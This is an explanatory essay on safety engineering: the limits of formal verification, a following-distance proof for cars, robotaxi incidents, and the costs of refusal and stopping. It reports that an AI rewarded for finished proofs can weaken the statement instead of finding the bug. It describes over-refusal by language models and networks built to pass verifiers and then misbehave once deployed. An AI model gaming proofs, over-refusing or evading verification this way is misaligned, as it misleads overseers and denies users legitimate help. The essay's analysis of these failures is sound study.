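Several verified systems have had bugs in the parts that the proofs did not cover. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one company that makes verified cryptographic code, describes a library that produced wrong outputs because of a fault in its intrinsics, the layer that calls special processor instructions. Blaming that layer rather than the verified code was accurate, but users' data was still corrupted. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, written after the bug was discovered, Gunton (2026) explains that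 the proofs had covered only certain parts of the system.

There is good evidence that verification removes bugs from the parts of a program it covers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but in CompCert they found them only in the unverified parts, even after about six years of processor time.

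A proof that is easy to produce may also establish very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a required condition that is defined as always true, so any program satisfies it and the checker accepts the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that rewarding an AI for completing proofs can reward it for weakening the statement instead of finding the bug. They cite a study in which an AI produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The checking software could process 89.5 per cent of them, but only 60.5 per cent had the same meaning as the original.

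The same can happen with models of programs. Another team asked Claude to describe how a widely used database coordinates its copies. Claude's description was close to the textbook version of the method and passed every check, but it bore little resemblance to the database's actual code.

Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, instead of speaking of "formally verified software." He observes that when proofs took years, readers could assume that experts had chosen a property worth proving. That assumption is no longer reasonable when an AI can produce a proof in an afternoon.

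### A proof about two cars

The description of a processor can be very accurate, because its makers build it to match a manual. Proofs about the physical world need assumptions about things that nobody designed to match a manual, such as a wet road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

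d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond when the front car brakes. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating, at a rate of at most *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*, which is at least as large as *b*. (If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.)

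The first three terms add up to the longest distance the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the front car's shortest stopping distance. Proving that the cars never collide requires considering only the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates as much as it can and then brakes as gently as the rule allows. Any other permitted behavior leaves the front car further ahead, or the rear car further back, at every moment.

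In the worst case, the gap may grow at first if the front car is faster. But while both cars are moving, the front car slows at least as quickly as the rear car, so its speed relative to the rear car never increases. Once the gap starts to shrink, it therefore keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, which means the smallest gap is either the starting gap or the final one. The final gap is the starting gap minus the value of the formula, so if the starting gap is larger than *d*, both gaps are positive and the cars never touch.

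Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and that ρ is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 5 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1 + 32²/10 − 30²/16 = 31 + 102.4 − 56.25 ≈ 77 metres

The table shows the worst case if the rear car keeps this gap but one assumption is false. The rear car's available room is the gap plus the distance the front car travels before it stops.

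| Situation | Distance the rear car needs | Room available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assumption is true | 133 m | 133 m | The rear car stops just in time |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 156 m | 133 m | It hits the stationary front car at 54 km/h |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 159 m | 133 m | It hits the stationary front car at 52 km/h |
| The front car hits a parked lorry and stops within 5 metres | 133 m | 82 m | The rear car hits it at 81 km/h |

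An extra half-second of response time can turn a guaranteed stop into a serious crash, but only if the front car also brakes as hard as possible and the rear car accelerates until it responds. The proof has no mistakes, but it applies only to the first of the four rows.

The designers could assume a response time of 1.5 seconds instead, which would raise the gap to about 100 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would pull into a gap that long, and the car would have to fall back again each time. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that a car that allowed for the worst combinations of road surface, slope and braking ability might have to drive much more cautiously than other traffic. They also found that for some realistic conditions no setting of the rule could assure safety.

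Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues accept that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it. Their rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, which is why they are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the last row of the table, the rear car followed the rule and would not be to blame, but its passengers could still be killed.

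### Proofs about neural networks

An automated car usually relies on a neural network to detect the car ahead. A network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training, so its code doesn't contain readable steps like those in the door controller. Verifiers can still prove some properties of a network, most commonly local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular input alters the network's answer.

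One method is to replace each number in the calculation with a range. Suppose a tiny network receives a distance *x* between 9 and 11 metres and calculates two intermediate values, max(0, *x* − 8) and max(0, 12 − *x*). Each lies between 1 and 3. If the output is their sum, the method gives a range of 2 to 6.

The true output is 4 for every distance in the range, because whenever one value rises the other falls by the same amount. The method doesn't account for this because it treats the two values separately. If the specification required an output above 2.5, the verifier would fail to prove that the network meets it, even though it does. The verifier could then split the range and try again. For distances from 9 to 10, one value lies between 1 and 2 and the other between 2 and 3, so the output is at least 3. The output is also at least 3 for distances from 10 to 11, so the proof succeeds.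 A large network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. For example, they proved that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Newer tools can check some image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers, but large language models have many thousands of times more.

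Besides the obstacle of size, *Science of Safe AI* notes that many important properties have no mathematical form. Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a network detects every pedestrian. Researchers usually prove instead that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't cover rain or fog, which change an image in different ways.

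Even a proof of local robustness may not apply to the network once it is in use. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0. If the computer subtracts 100 million first and then adds 1, the result is 1.

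Many neural network verifiers prove bounds on the result that perfect arithmetic would give, but computers round their results, and the bounds need not hold after rounding. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity exploited this in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Such a network could pass verification and then misbehave once deployed. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

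The three researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the experiment does not measure how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. Such failures are probably rare, except where the network's answer was already borderline, but someone who supplies a network could hide such a trick in it. Verifying the exact arithmetic of the deployed computer would address this, much as Anthropic and Theorem verified compiled programs instead of source code. Szász and his colleagues argue that this is computationally much harder.

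### Leveson's objection and Guaranteed Safe AI

Leveson doubts that more powerful verifiers would prevent many accidents. She writes in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and complex physical systems such as chemical plants have no complete mathematical model.

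Leveson's claim about accidents is hard to reconcile with the Therac-25, because she and Turner had described mistakes in its code. She explains such cases by tracing the flawed code back to inadequate requirements. But if requirements are supposed to be complete, nearly any bug can count as a missing requirement, which makes her claim difficult to disprove. If someone had written down that the Therac-25's intense beam must never reach a patient directly, trying to prove that the software met this requirement would probably have exposed the race condition.

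Checking two models for consistency can also be more useful than she suggests. Mars Polar Lander's software specification left out a restriction in the spacecraft's requirements on using touchdown data early. If engineers had written both documents in a formal language and tried to prove that the specification implied the requirements, the proof would have failed because of the missing restriction. A proof would not have helped the child below the light beam, because neither document would have mentioned the child.

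Leveson's evidence also concerns accidents, so her argument is stronger for safety than for security. Attackers look for different weaknesses. A memory error that would almost never occur by chance can be easy to trigger on purpose, and the proofs about the 123 libraries rule out such errors within their model.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of a harmful outcome. The rule for following distance has the same structure on a small scale, and its model of the world consists of the laws of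 motion and the braking limits.

The proposal partly answers Leveson, since engineers must also formalise the requirements and the physical system. It does not show that they can do this well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that models of the physical world will be too incomplete, and measurements of its current state too poor, to support strong guarantees about complicated threats. He also doubted that anyone could check whether a physical device matched its mathematical description. A car's brakes, for instance, may have worn down since the last inspection.

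Two older objections appear in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. His reason is that physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics, which could make a proof irrelevant. This is a minor worry for most machines, as no likely discovery would change how far a car travels while braking. The paper also quotes a claim that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments. That claim is too strong, because the proof about the two cars needs only a limit on how hard the front car can brake, not a prediction of when or whether its driver will brake. Guarantees are possible in an unpredictable environment if engineers can find limits that hold, but the row with the parked lorry shows how easily a plausible limit can be wrong.

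Using probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty. If the model allows for a small chance that the brakes are weaker than expected, somebody has to estimate that chance. A guarantee of at most one death in a billion hours would then depend on estimates that testing can rarely confirm.

The results of 2026 support one part of the proposal. AI can now write proofs that would have taken experts years, so the verifier is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2024. But the new proofs concern software running on processors, where engineers already had precise models and could state clearly what they wanted. There has been no comparable progress in describing how a drug affects the body, or in defining which effects on a society count as harm. The guarantees Dalrymple and his colleagues want look most realistic for parts of an engineered system, such as the program that limits a car's speed, and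 least realistic for an AI that gives advice on any subject.

### An impossibility theorem about safe AI

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time, as they define these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving any given problem that a person can provably solve.

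In the simplest version of the proof, a system A takes a program as input and must determine whether that program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs that G always stops, and stops at once if A gives any other output.

If A claimed that G always stops, the claim would be false. A safe system therefore never makes this claim, so G does always stop. Anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never give the answer. People can therefore provably solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because somebody could write a new program about the retrained system.

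The theorem depends heavily on the word "never". A system that tosses a coin to decide whether to answer "it always stops" or "it doesn't" has an even chance of being right about any program, so it is an AGI at this task by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. A more cautious system could make such a guess with a probability of one in 500,000 and otherwise answer "don't know". On any question, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of making a false claim and the same chance of being right. It would still be an AGI by their definition, and a regulator who tolerated an error rate of one in a million would have no objection to it. But it would be useless, so the example shows a weakness in the definitions, not a way to build safe AI.

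Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version with a looser requirement, which lets the system give probabilistic answers as long as they are calibrated. If the system answers "stops" with some probability, the program's actual chance of stopping must be within 0.25 of that probability. This still rules out rare guesses, because a system that answers "stops" one time in a million about a program that is certain to stop is off by almost 1.

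Their definition of safety also has little to do with harm. A harms no one by answering "don't know" about G. A door controller makes no claims about other programs, so it could satisfy the definition while opening the doors at full speed. A later version of the paper replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines in general. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is error-prone, and someone could write a similar program that asks a particular person about itself.

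One of their later theorems concerns a system that checks whether other programs ever enter a harmful state. If the checker is accurate and trusted, there will be some program that people can prove harmless but the checker can't. This matters if one AI has to approve programs that another AI writes. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove harmless will sometimes reject harmless ones, but it won't approve a harmful one as long as its model and specification are right.

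The same answer applies to a related argument about AI systems that rewrite themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that people can check such a system at a fixed moment, but that no algorithm can keep verifying it through every change it makes to itself. Engineers could instead allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. The system would miss some harmless improvements, and how much it loses depends on how often a useful change is too complicated to prove safe.

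## What if stopping is also dangerous?

When a checker rejects a harmless program, usually the worst result is that somebody misses out on an improvement. The same caution suits many machines because they have a safe state, a condition they can enter to avoid harm when something goes wrong. For a lathe or a train, the safe state is usually a standstill, but an airliner at 10,000 metres has no safe state it can reach immediately. Stopping can also endanger other people. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may protect its own passengers but delay help to people in a burning house.

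### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

Engineers call a system fail-safe if its failures leave it in a safe state. On most trains, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the brakes come on. The designers don't have to foresee every way the pipe could leak, because every serious leak has the same result.

A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure. It differs from a fail-safe system mainly in how long it takes to reach a safe state. An aircraft is safe once parked on the ground, but it may need three hours to get there, and its controls have to work until then. A train may need only a minute to stop, but the nearest place to stop isn't always the safest, since passengers may be unable to escape a fire in a tunnel. Some German trains therefore let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train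 is out of the tunnel.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-halt system as one that fails only by halting, and a fail-safe system as one that has only minor failures, in both cases "to an acceptable extent". A fail-halt computer is therefore fail-safe only if halting does little harm, which depends on the machine it is part of. Halting may be harmless in a parked train's computer but deadly in an aircraft's flight controls. Ariane 5's navigation units shut down after an error, as their specification required, and the rocket was lost.

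A system that can stop safely needs less redundancy than one that has to keep running. Two computers that compare their results are enough for a train, because any disagreement can trigger the brakes. An aircraft's computers also have to identify which result is wrong, so designers may use three and take a majority vote.

Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a journey, independently of the others. The train's two computers will stop it on about one journey in 500. The aircraft's three computers will lose their majority on about three flights in a million, the same figure as for the reactor's three shutdown channels.

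That figure assumes that the aircraft always copes with the first failure. Avižienis and colleagues call the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance mechanism its coverage, and say that poor coverage drastically limits dependability. If the aircraft mishandles one first failure in 100, those mishandled failures cause about 30 losses of control in a million flights, ten times as many as double failures do. Voting can also hide the loss of a computer. If one has already failed unnoticed, a failure in either of the other two can leave the vote without a correct majority, and the risk of losing control rises to about 2,000 in a million. A fail-operational system therefore has to report the failures it survives.

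Designers can also provide degraded modes, in which a system offers only part of its normal service. An aircraft might lose its autopilot but keep its manual controls, and a train with a faulty signal receiver might continue at walking pace. The last degraded mode is often a controlled shutdown.

Avižienis and colleagues note a conflict between availability and safety. The conflict is mild when a false trip makes a chemical plant lose only some production. But if other people's safety depends on the service, or on the road that a stopped machine is blocking, stopping replaces one danger with another.

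### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in front of oncoming traffic. A human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

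| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

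The car stopped, then moved again a twentieth of a second later to find a better place to stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was supposed to reduce both danger and disruption after a collision by having the car either stay put or pull out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. The software misclassified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

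"Minimal risk condition" is the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach. Koopman points out that the term overstates how safe that state is. The document that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option.

The degraded mode probably prevented worse injuries, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. But the software had detected only that a wheel was slipping, not that a person trapped there was the cause, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

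Whether the car was "safe" depends on which definition we use. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so on a narrow reading the car met ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. A stricter reader could object that the standard also counts unintended behavior as a malfunction, and Cruise admitted that pulling over was not the response it wanted. If we judge the risk unreasonable, the car fell short of ISO 21448, which covers hazards from gaps in the specification and limits of the technology. It clearly did not meet Leveson's definition of safety, which is freedom from accidents or losses.

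Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 270 million miles, as Waymo's had by June 2026, would have about 3 to 27 such collisions. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, accepted in its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), that the recall addressed the defect, and noted that Cruise had since gone out of business.

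Staying put has risks too, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Suppose that one in 10,000 collisions leaves a person under the car, and that a car left in the road for 20 minutes has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a second crash with an injury. Over 10,000 collisions, a fleet that always pulls over at once would drag one person, while one that always stays put would drag nobody but cause five injuries in second crashes. If the cars instead wait 30 seconds for a remote assistant to check the cameras, and then pull over if the way is clear, second crashes during the wait would injure about 0.1 people on average.

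The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting briefly for remote help, as Koopman recommends, is better than always staying stopped or always moving. In the real crash, the remote assistants connected within five seconds, and one reported seeing the pedestrian on the car's hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise's designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

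### Fire engines and stopped cars

That criticism had come largely from San Francisco's fire department. By 8 August 2023 it had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). In June it had renamed the reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Koopman and Widen give a later total of 74. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, says in a KUNC (2023) radio report, "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles".

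The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists cars that blocked a fire station or the route to an emergency, but also cars that drove into the scene of a fire or nearly hit firefighters. The totals therefore include incidents other than dangerous stops. They also depend on how often crews wrote reports, so we can't tell whether the increase from 55 to 74 means the cars were getting worse.

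According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person. If a car stopped because it was unsure what to do, and delayed a fire engine for two minutes without further consequences, it was therefore safe by Leveson's definition. It also met ISO 26262's definition if it stopped as its designers intended. It did not meet the US military's definition, because a blocked fire engine is a condition that can lead to death or injury. Whether it met Guide 51's definition depends on whether society tolerates the risk, and the city's officials plainly did not.

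The size of that risk is hard to estimate. San Francisco's county transportation authority complained in its presentation *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (SFCTA, 2023) that state and federal data collection missed incidents of this kind. A comparison based only on crashes does not count a blocked ambulance at all. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found the same pattern three years later. Waymo's data showed far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but its cars were still disrupting emergency responses.

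Robotaxis probably still prevent more harm by reducing crashes than they cause by blocking the road. That doesn't help someone whose ambulance is delayed, but the blockages can be reduced without causing many more crashes. The city asked the companies to keep their cars away from active emergencies and to let firefighters move the cars. It also began sending the companies the location of each active fire and how far to stay from it.

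### When a whole fleet stops

A car that waits for remote help needs a working connection and a person who is free to answer. In August 2023, a group of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district. Koopman and Widen report an explanation that a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network. Each car avoided the danger of driving on without support, and would have satisfied a safety property that a car must never proceed without a connection. But together they blocked a street, so they failed the military's definition, just as the car in front of the fire engine did.

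Two months later, the SFCTA presentation warned that power cuts, phone outages or software failures could disable many cars at once during a disaster. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped at intersections, some in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

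Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that this had worked in smaller outages. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

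Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten workers can each answer three requests a minute, or 30 in total. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. By then the stopped cars may be causing more requests. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which a system that handles each car separately cannot plan.

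Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights. The company suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive lists Waymo's longer-term fixes as new emergency procedures, updated training for first responders, and software that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Cars that send fewer requests for human checks will spend less time waiting, but people will have fewer chances to catch their mistakes. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often those checks prevented crashes.

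The next strandings had other causes. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, says that the cars had been idling in holiday gridlock and that the blockage lasted for hours. A car with a flat battery can't pull over, so its designers need to set aside enough energy for that manoeuvre, as airlines carry reserve fuel. In November, several cars got stuck at flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

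Stopping at a flooded street is often the right decision for one car, but it becomes a problem when every car in a district stops at the same time. Software that recognises power cuts won't help when something else makes the cars stop. Firefighters who can move a stranded car by hand can clear it without knowing the cause.

### Refusing to answer

A language model's refusal to answer can also be dangerous, although refusing has much the same appeal as a safe state. If a model declines every question about poisons, nobody can use its answers to poison anyone, but it may also delay a parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous because their toddler has just swallowed some.

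*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines should sometimes refuse their users' commands. One of its examples is a robot guide dog that disobeys the command "go" because a driver is running a red light. The paper notes that it is easy to build a machine that refuses, because it only has to ignore its user, but argues that a refusal should come with reasons and that people should be able to override some refusals. Under its scheme, a user may overrule a machine that refuses in order to protect that user, but not one that refuses in order to protect somebody else.

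The scheme is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a robot. The guide dog can see the car, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether a question about tablets comes from a parent or a poisoner. If users can override a refusal by claiming a good reason, a poisoner can lie to get the answer.

A model will make some mistakes of both kinds, so a fair test needs both dangerous requests that it should refuse and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table uses invented figures for three models, each given 100 dangerous requests and 9,900 harmless ones.

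| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 9,900 |
| Cautious | 99% | 10% | 1 | 990 |
| Permissive | 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 |

A company that published only the number of harmful answers would rank the useless model first. Replacing the permissive model with the cautious one prevents four harmful answers but adds 792 wrongful refusals, or 198 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade is worthwhile if the answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they explain how to pick a cheap lock. The refusals also vary in how much harm they do. Most users can look elsewhere and lose a few minutes, but that delay may matter a great deal to the parent.

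A model also has options between answering in full and refusing. It could tell the parent to call a poison control centre at once, give the number, and explain which symptoms need an ambulance, without stating the lethal dose. This degraded mode gives the parent most of the useful information while giving a poisoner very little.

### Stating the cost of doing nothing

The rule behind all these decisions is simple to write down. A system should stop when

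risk of continuing > risk of stopping

A requirement that mentions only the harm a system might do by acting in effect sets the risk of stopping to zero. Any risk of continuing, however small, is then a reason to stop. No car can be certain that the road ahead is clear, so a car that strictly followed such a requirement would never move.

Thomas's analysis of the train doors avoids this by asking, for every command, what happens if the controller withholds it. Robotaxi designers could do the same and write requirements in pairs. For example, one could say that the car must not move while a person may be underneath it, and the other that if the car blocks an emergency vehicle, it must clear the way within 30 seconds or let a firefighter move it. These conflict when a person is under the car and a fire engine is behind it, so the designers also have to state which requirement comes first. Here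 it should be the one protecting the person, because the fire engine may be able to take another street.

The 30-second limit is debatable, and a fire department would probably want a shorter one than a robotaxi company would. But once the limit is in writing, they can argue about it before an emergency, and engineers can test whether the cars meet it. If the first requirement were the only one, a company could meet it by not running its cars at all.

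## Do the definitions fit systems that learn and operate in open environments?

A rule that a car must clear the way for a fire engine helps only if the car can recognise a fire engine. Similarly, most definitions of safety apply only under defined conditions, and depend on somebody noticing when those conditions no longer hold. For most machines, a driver, pilot or operator has done this.

### Who enforces the limits?

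An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi's ODD might include mapped city streets and light rain but exclude snow and unpaved roads. Safety cases have traditionally been limited in the same way, each covering only a given use in a given environment.

A driver who reads in the manual not to use cruise control on ice has to judge whether the road is icy. Koopman and Widen point out that when nobody is at the controls, this judgement falls by default to the automated system. It has to refuse trips that would take it outside its operational design domain (ODD), notice if conditions change on the way, and respond in a reasonably safe manner. Refusing trips is the easier task, but it isn't enough, because a car that set out under a sunny forecast can still meet a sudden downpour.

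Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A car can stay off freeways by checking its position on a map, but to stay out of floods it has to tell from its sensors whether the dark surface ahead is wet asphalt or half a metre of water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road in April 2026.

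People outside the car can enforce some of its limits. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside has to leave. Officials can't do this for a hazard they don't know about, such as a flood that nobody has reported.

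A car can also meet a definition that covers only the ODD and still endanger its passengers by leaving the ODD. If a company excludes flooded roads, its claim that the car is safe remains true even when the car drives into a flood.

### Shrinking the set of unknown hazards

Even inside its operational design domain (ODD), a car can meet situations its designers never considered. ISO 21448, which covers dangerous vehicle behavior that occurs without a malfunction, classifies situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

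| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows an ordinary van | Low sun blinds the car's camera |
| Unknown | The car meets a strange vehicle and happens to respond well | The car meets a strange vehicle and responds badly |

Under the standard, engineers try to shrink the two hazardous groups. They look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. They then improve the design or narrow the ODD, and test whether the car can now handle them. To find unknown hazards, they use simulations, randomised scenarios and test drives. They can release the car once they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

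A minor crash in San Francisco illustrates this process. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car was following an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. The car's software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, although the sensors had detected both. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report. The hazard had been unknown until then. Cruise updated the software two days later and subsequently recalled the earlier versions, which were in 300 vehicles. NHTSA (2023) described the defect as affecting predictions for articulated vehicles in general, including tractor trailers, so the hazard revealed by the crash was not limited to buses.

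Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying the company did not expect its cars to "run into the back of a city bus under any conditions". The bus that one of them hit was a common type of vehicle on an ordinary street, well inside the operational design domain (ODD). A list of the vehicles a car might meet would probably have included it, but the engineers had missed that their software could lose track of half of a bus.

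Finding such cases in advance is hard because the danger often comes from a combination of features. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that an obstacle may cause trouble only when other obstacles are in particular places. If a scenario has 20 features, each with ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer simulating a million of them every second would need about three million years to get through them all.

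Hodge and her colleagues therefore search selectively. One language model writes scenarios for a robot, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The program then writes more scenarios like the ones that caused trouble, or tries a different kind. They report that this finds more hazards than the methods they compared it with. The approach probably works best for hazards that people have written about, since language models learn from text.

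Engineers can also estimate how much they have yet to see. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a simple formula for this:

share of future observations that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations so far

If a fleet has logged 50,000 unusual situations, and 500 kinds of situation appear in the log only once, about 1 per cent of the unusual situations it meets next will be of a kind it has never met. For a fleet that meets 1,000 unusual situations a day, that is about ten, though most may be harmless.

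The estimate is reliable only if the future resembles the past, so it is of little use for a new city. It also depends on how people classify the encounters in the log. If they had labeled every encounter with a bus "bus", the log would not have shown that articulated buses were different.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 calls for the risk to be reasonable at the first release. If most of the danger comes from very many rare hazards, engineers may not find enough of them by then, although the standard provides for improvements afterwards. UL 4600 allows for this better because it requires developers to keep measuring, after release, whether the assumptions in their safety case hold.

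### Why a trained network may not notice anything strange

It would help if a car could at least recognise that it was facing something new. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker dressed in yellow. If the training images contained too few people in yellow, a neural network might not identify the worker as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

The network may also be confident in its mistake. A typical image classifier gives each category a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

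pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose the categories are barrel, cone and person, and the worker's image gets scores of 5, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 97.6 per cent for a barrel, 1.8 per cent for a cone and 0.7 per cent for a person. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between the scores matter. A figure of 97.6 per cent therefore means that "barrel" fits much better than the alternatives, but not necessarily that it fits well.

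Engineers can add a monitor that raises an alarm when all the raw scores are low or when an image looks unlike the training data. Such monitors can catch some strange inputs, but *Science of Safe AI* notes that a monitor has no access to the correct answer while the system is running, so it has to rely on indirect signs of a mistake.

Sometimes a learned system fails with no sign that its input is unusual. A network trained to detect obstacles may correctly classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a thin strip of plastic that can't damage a car. But it never learned that the tape means "keep out", because nothing in its training depended on knowing this. Robotaxis have driven through such tape and dragged it down the street.

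### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars similarly failed to keep out of freeway construction zones. After they entered several closed zones in the spring of 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. By then the company could not have called the problem unknown. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

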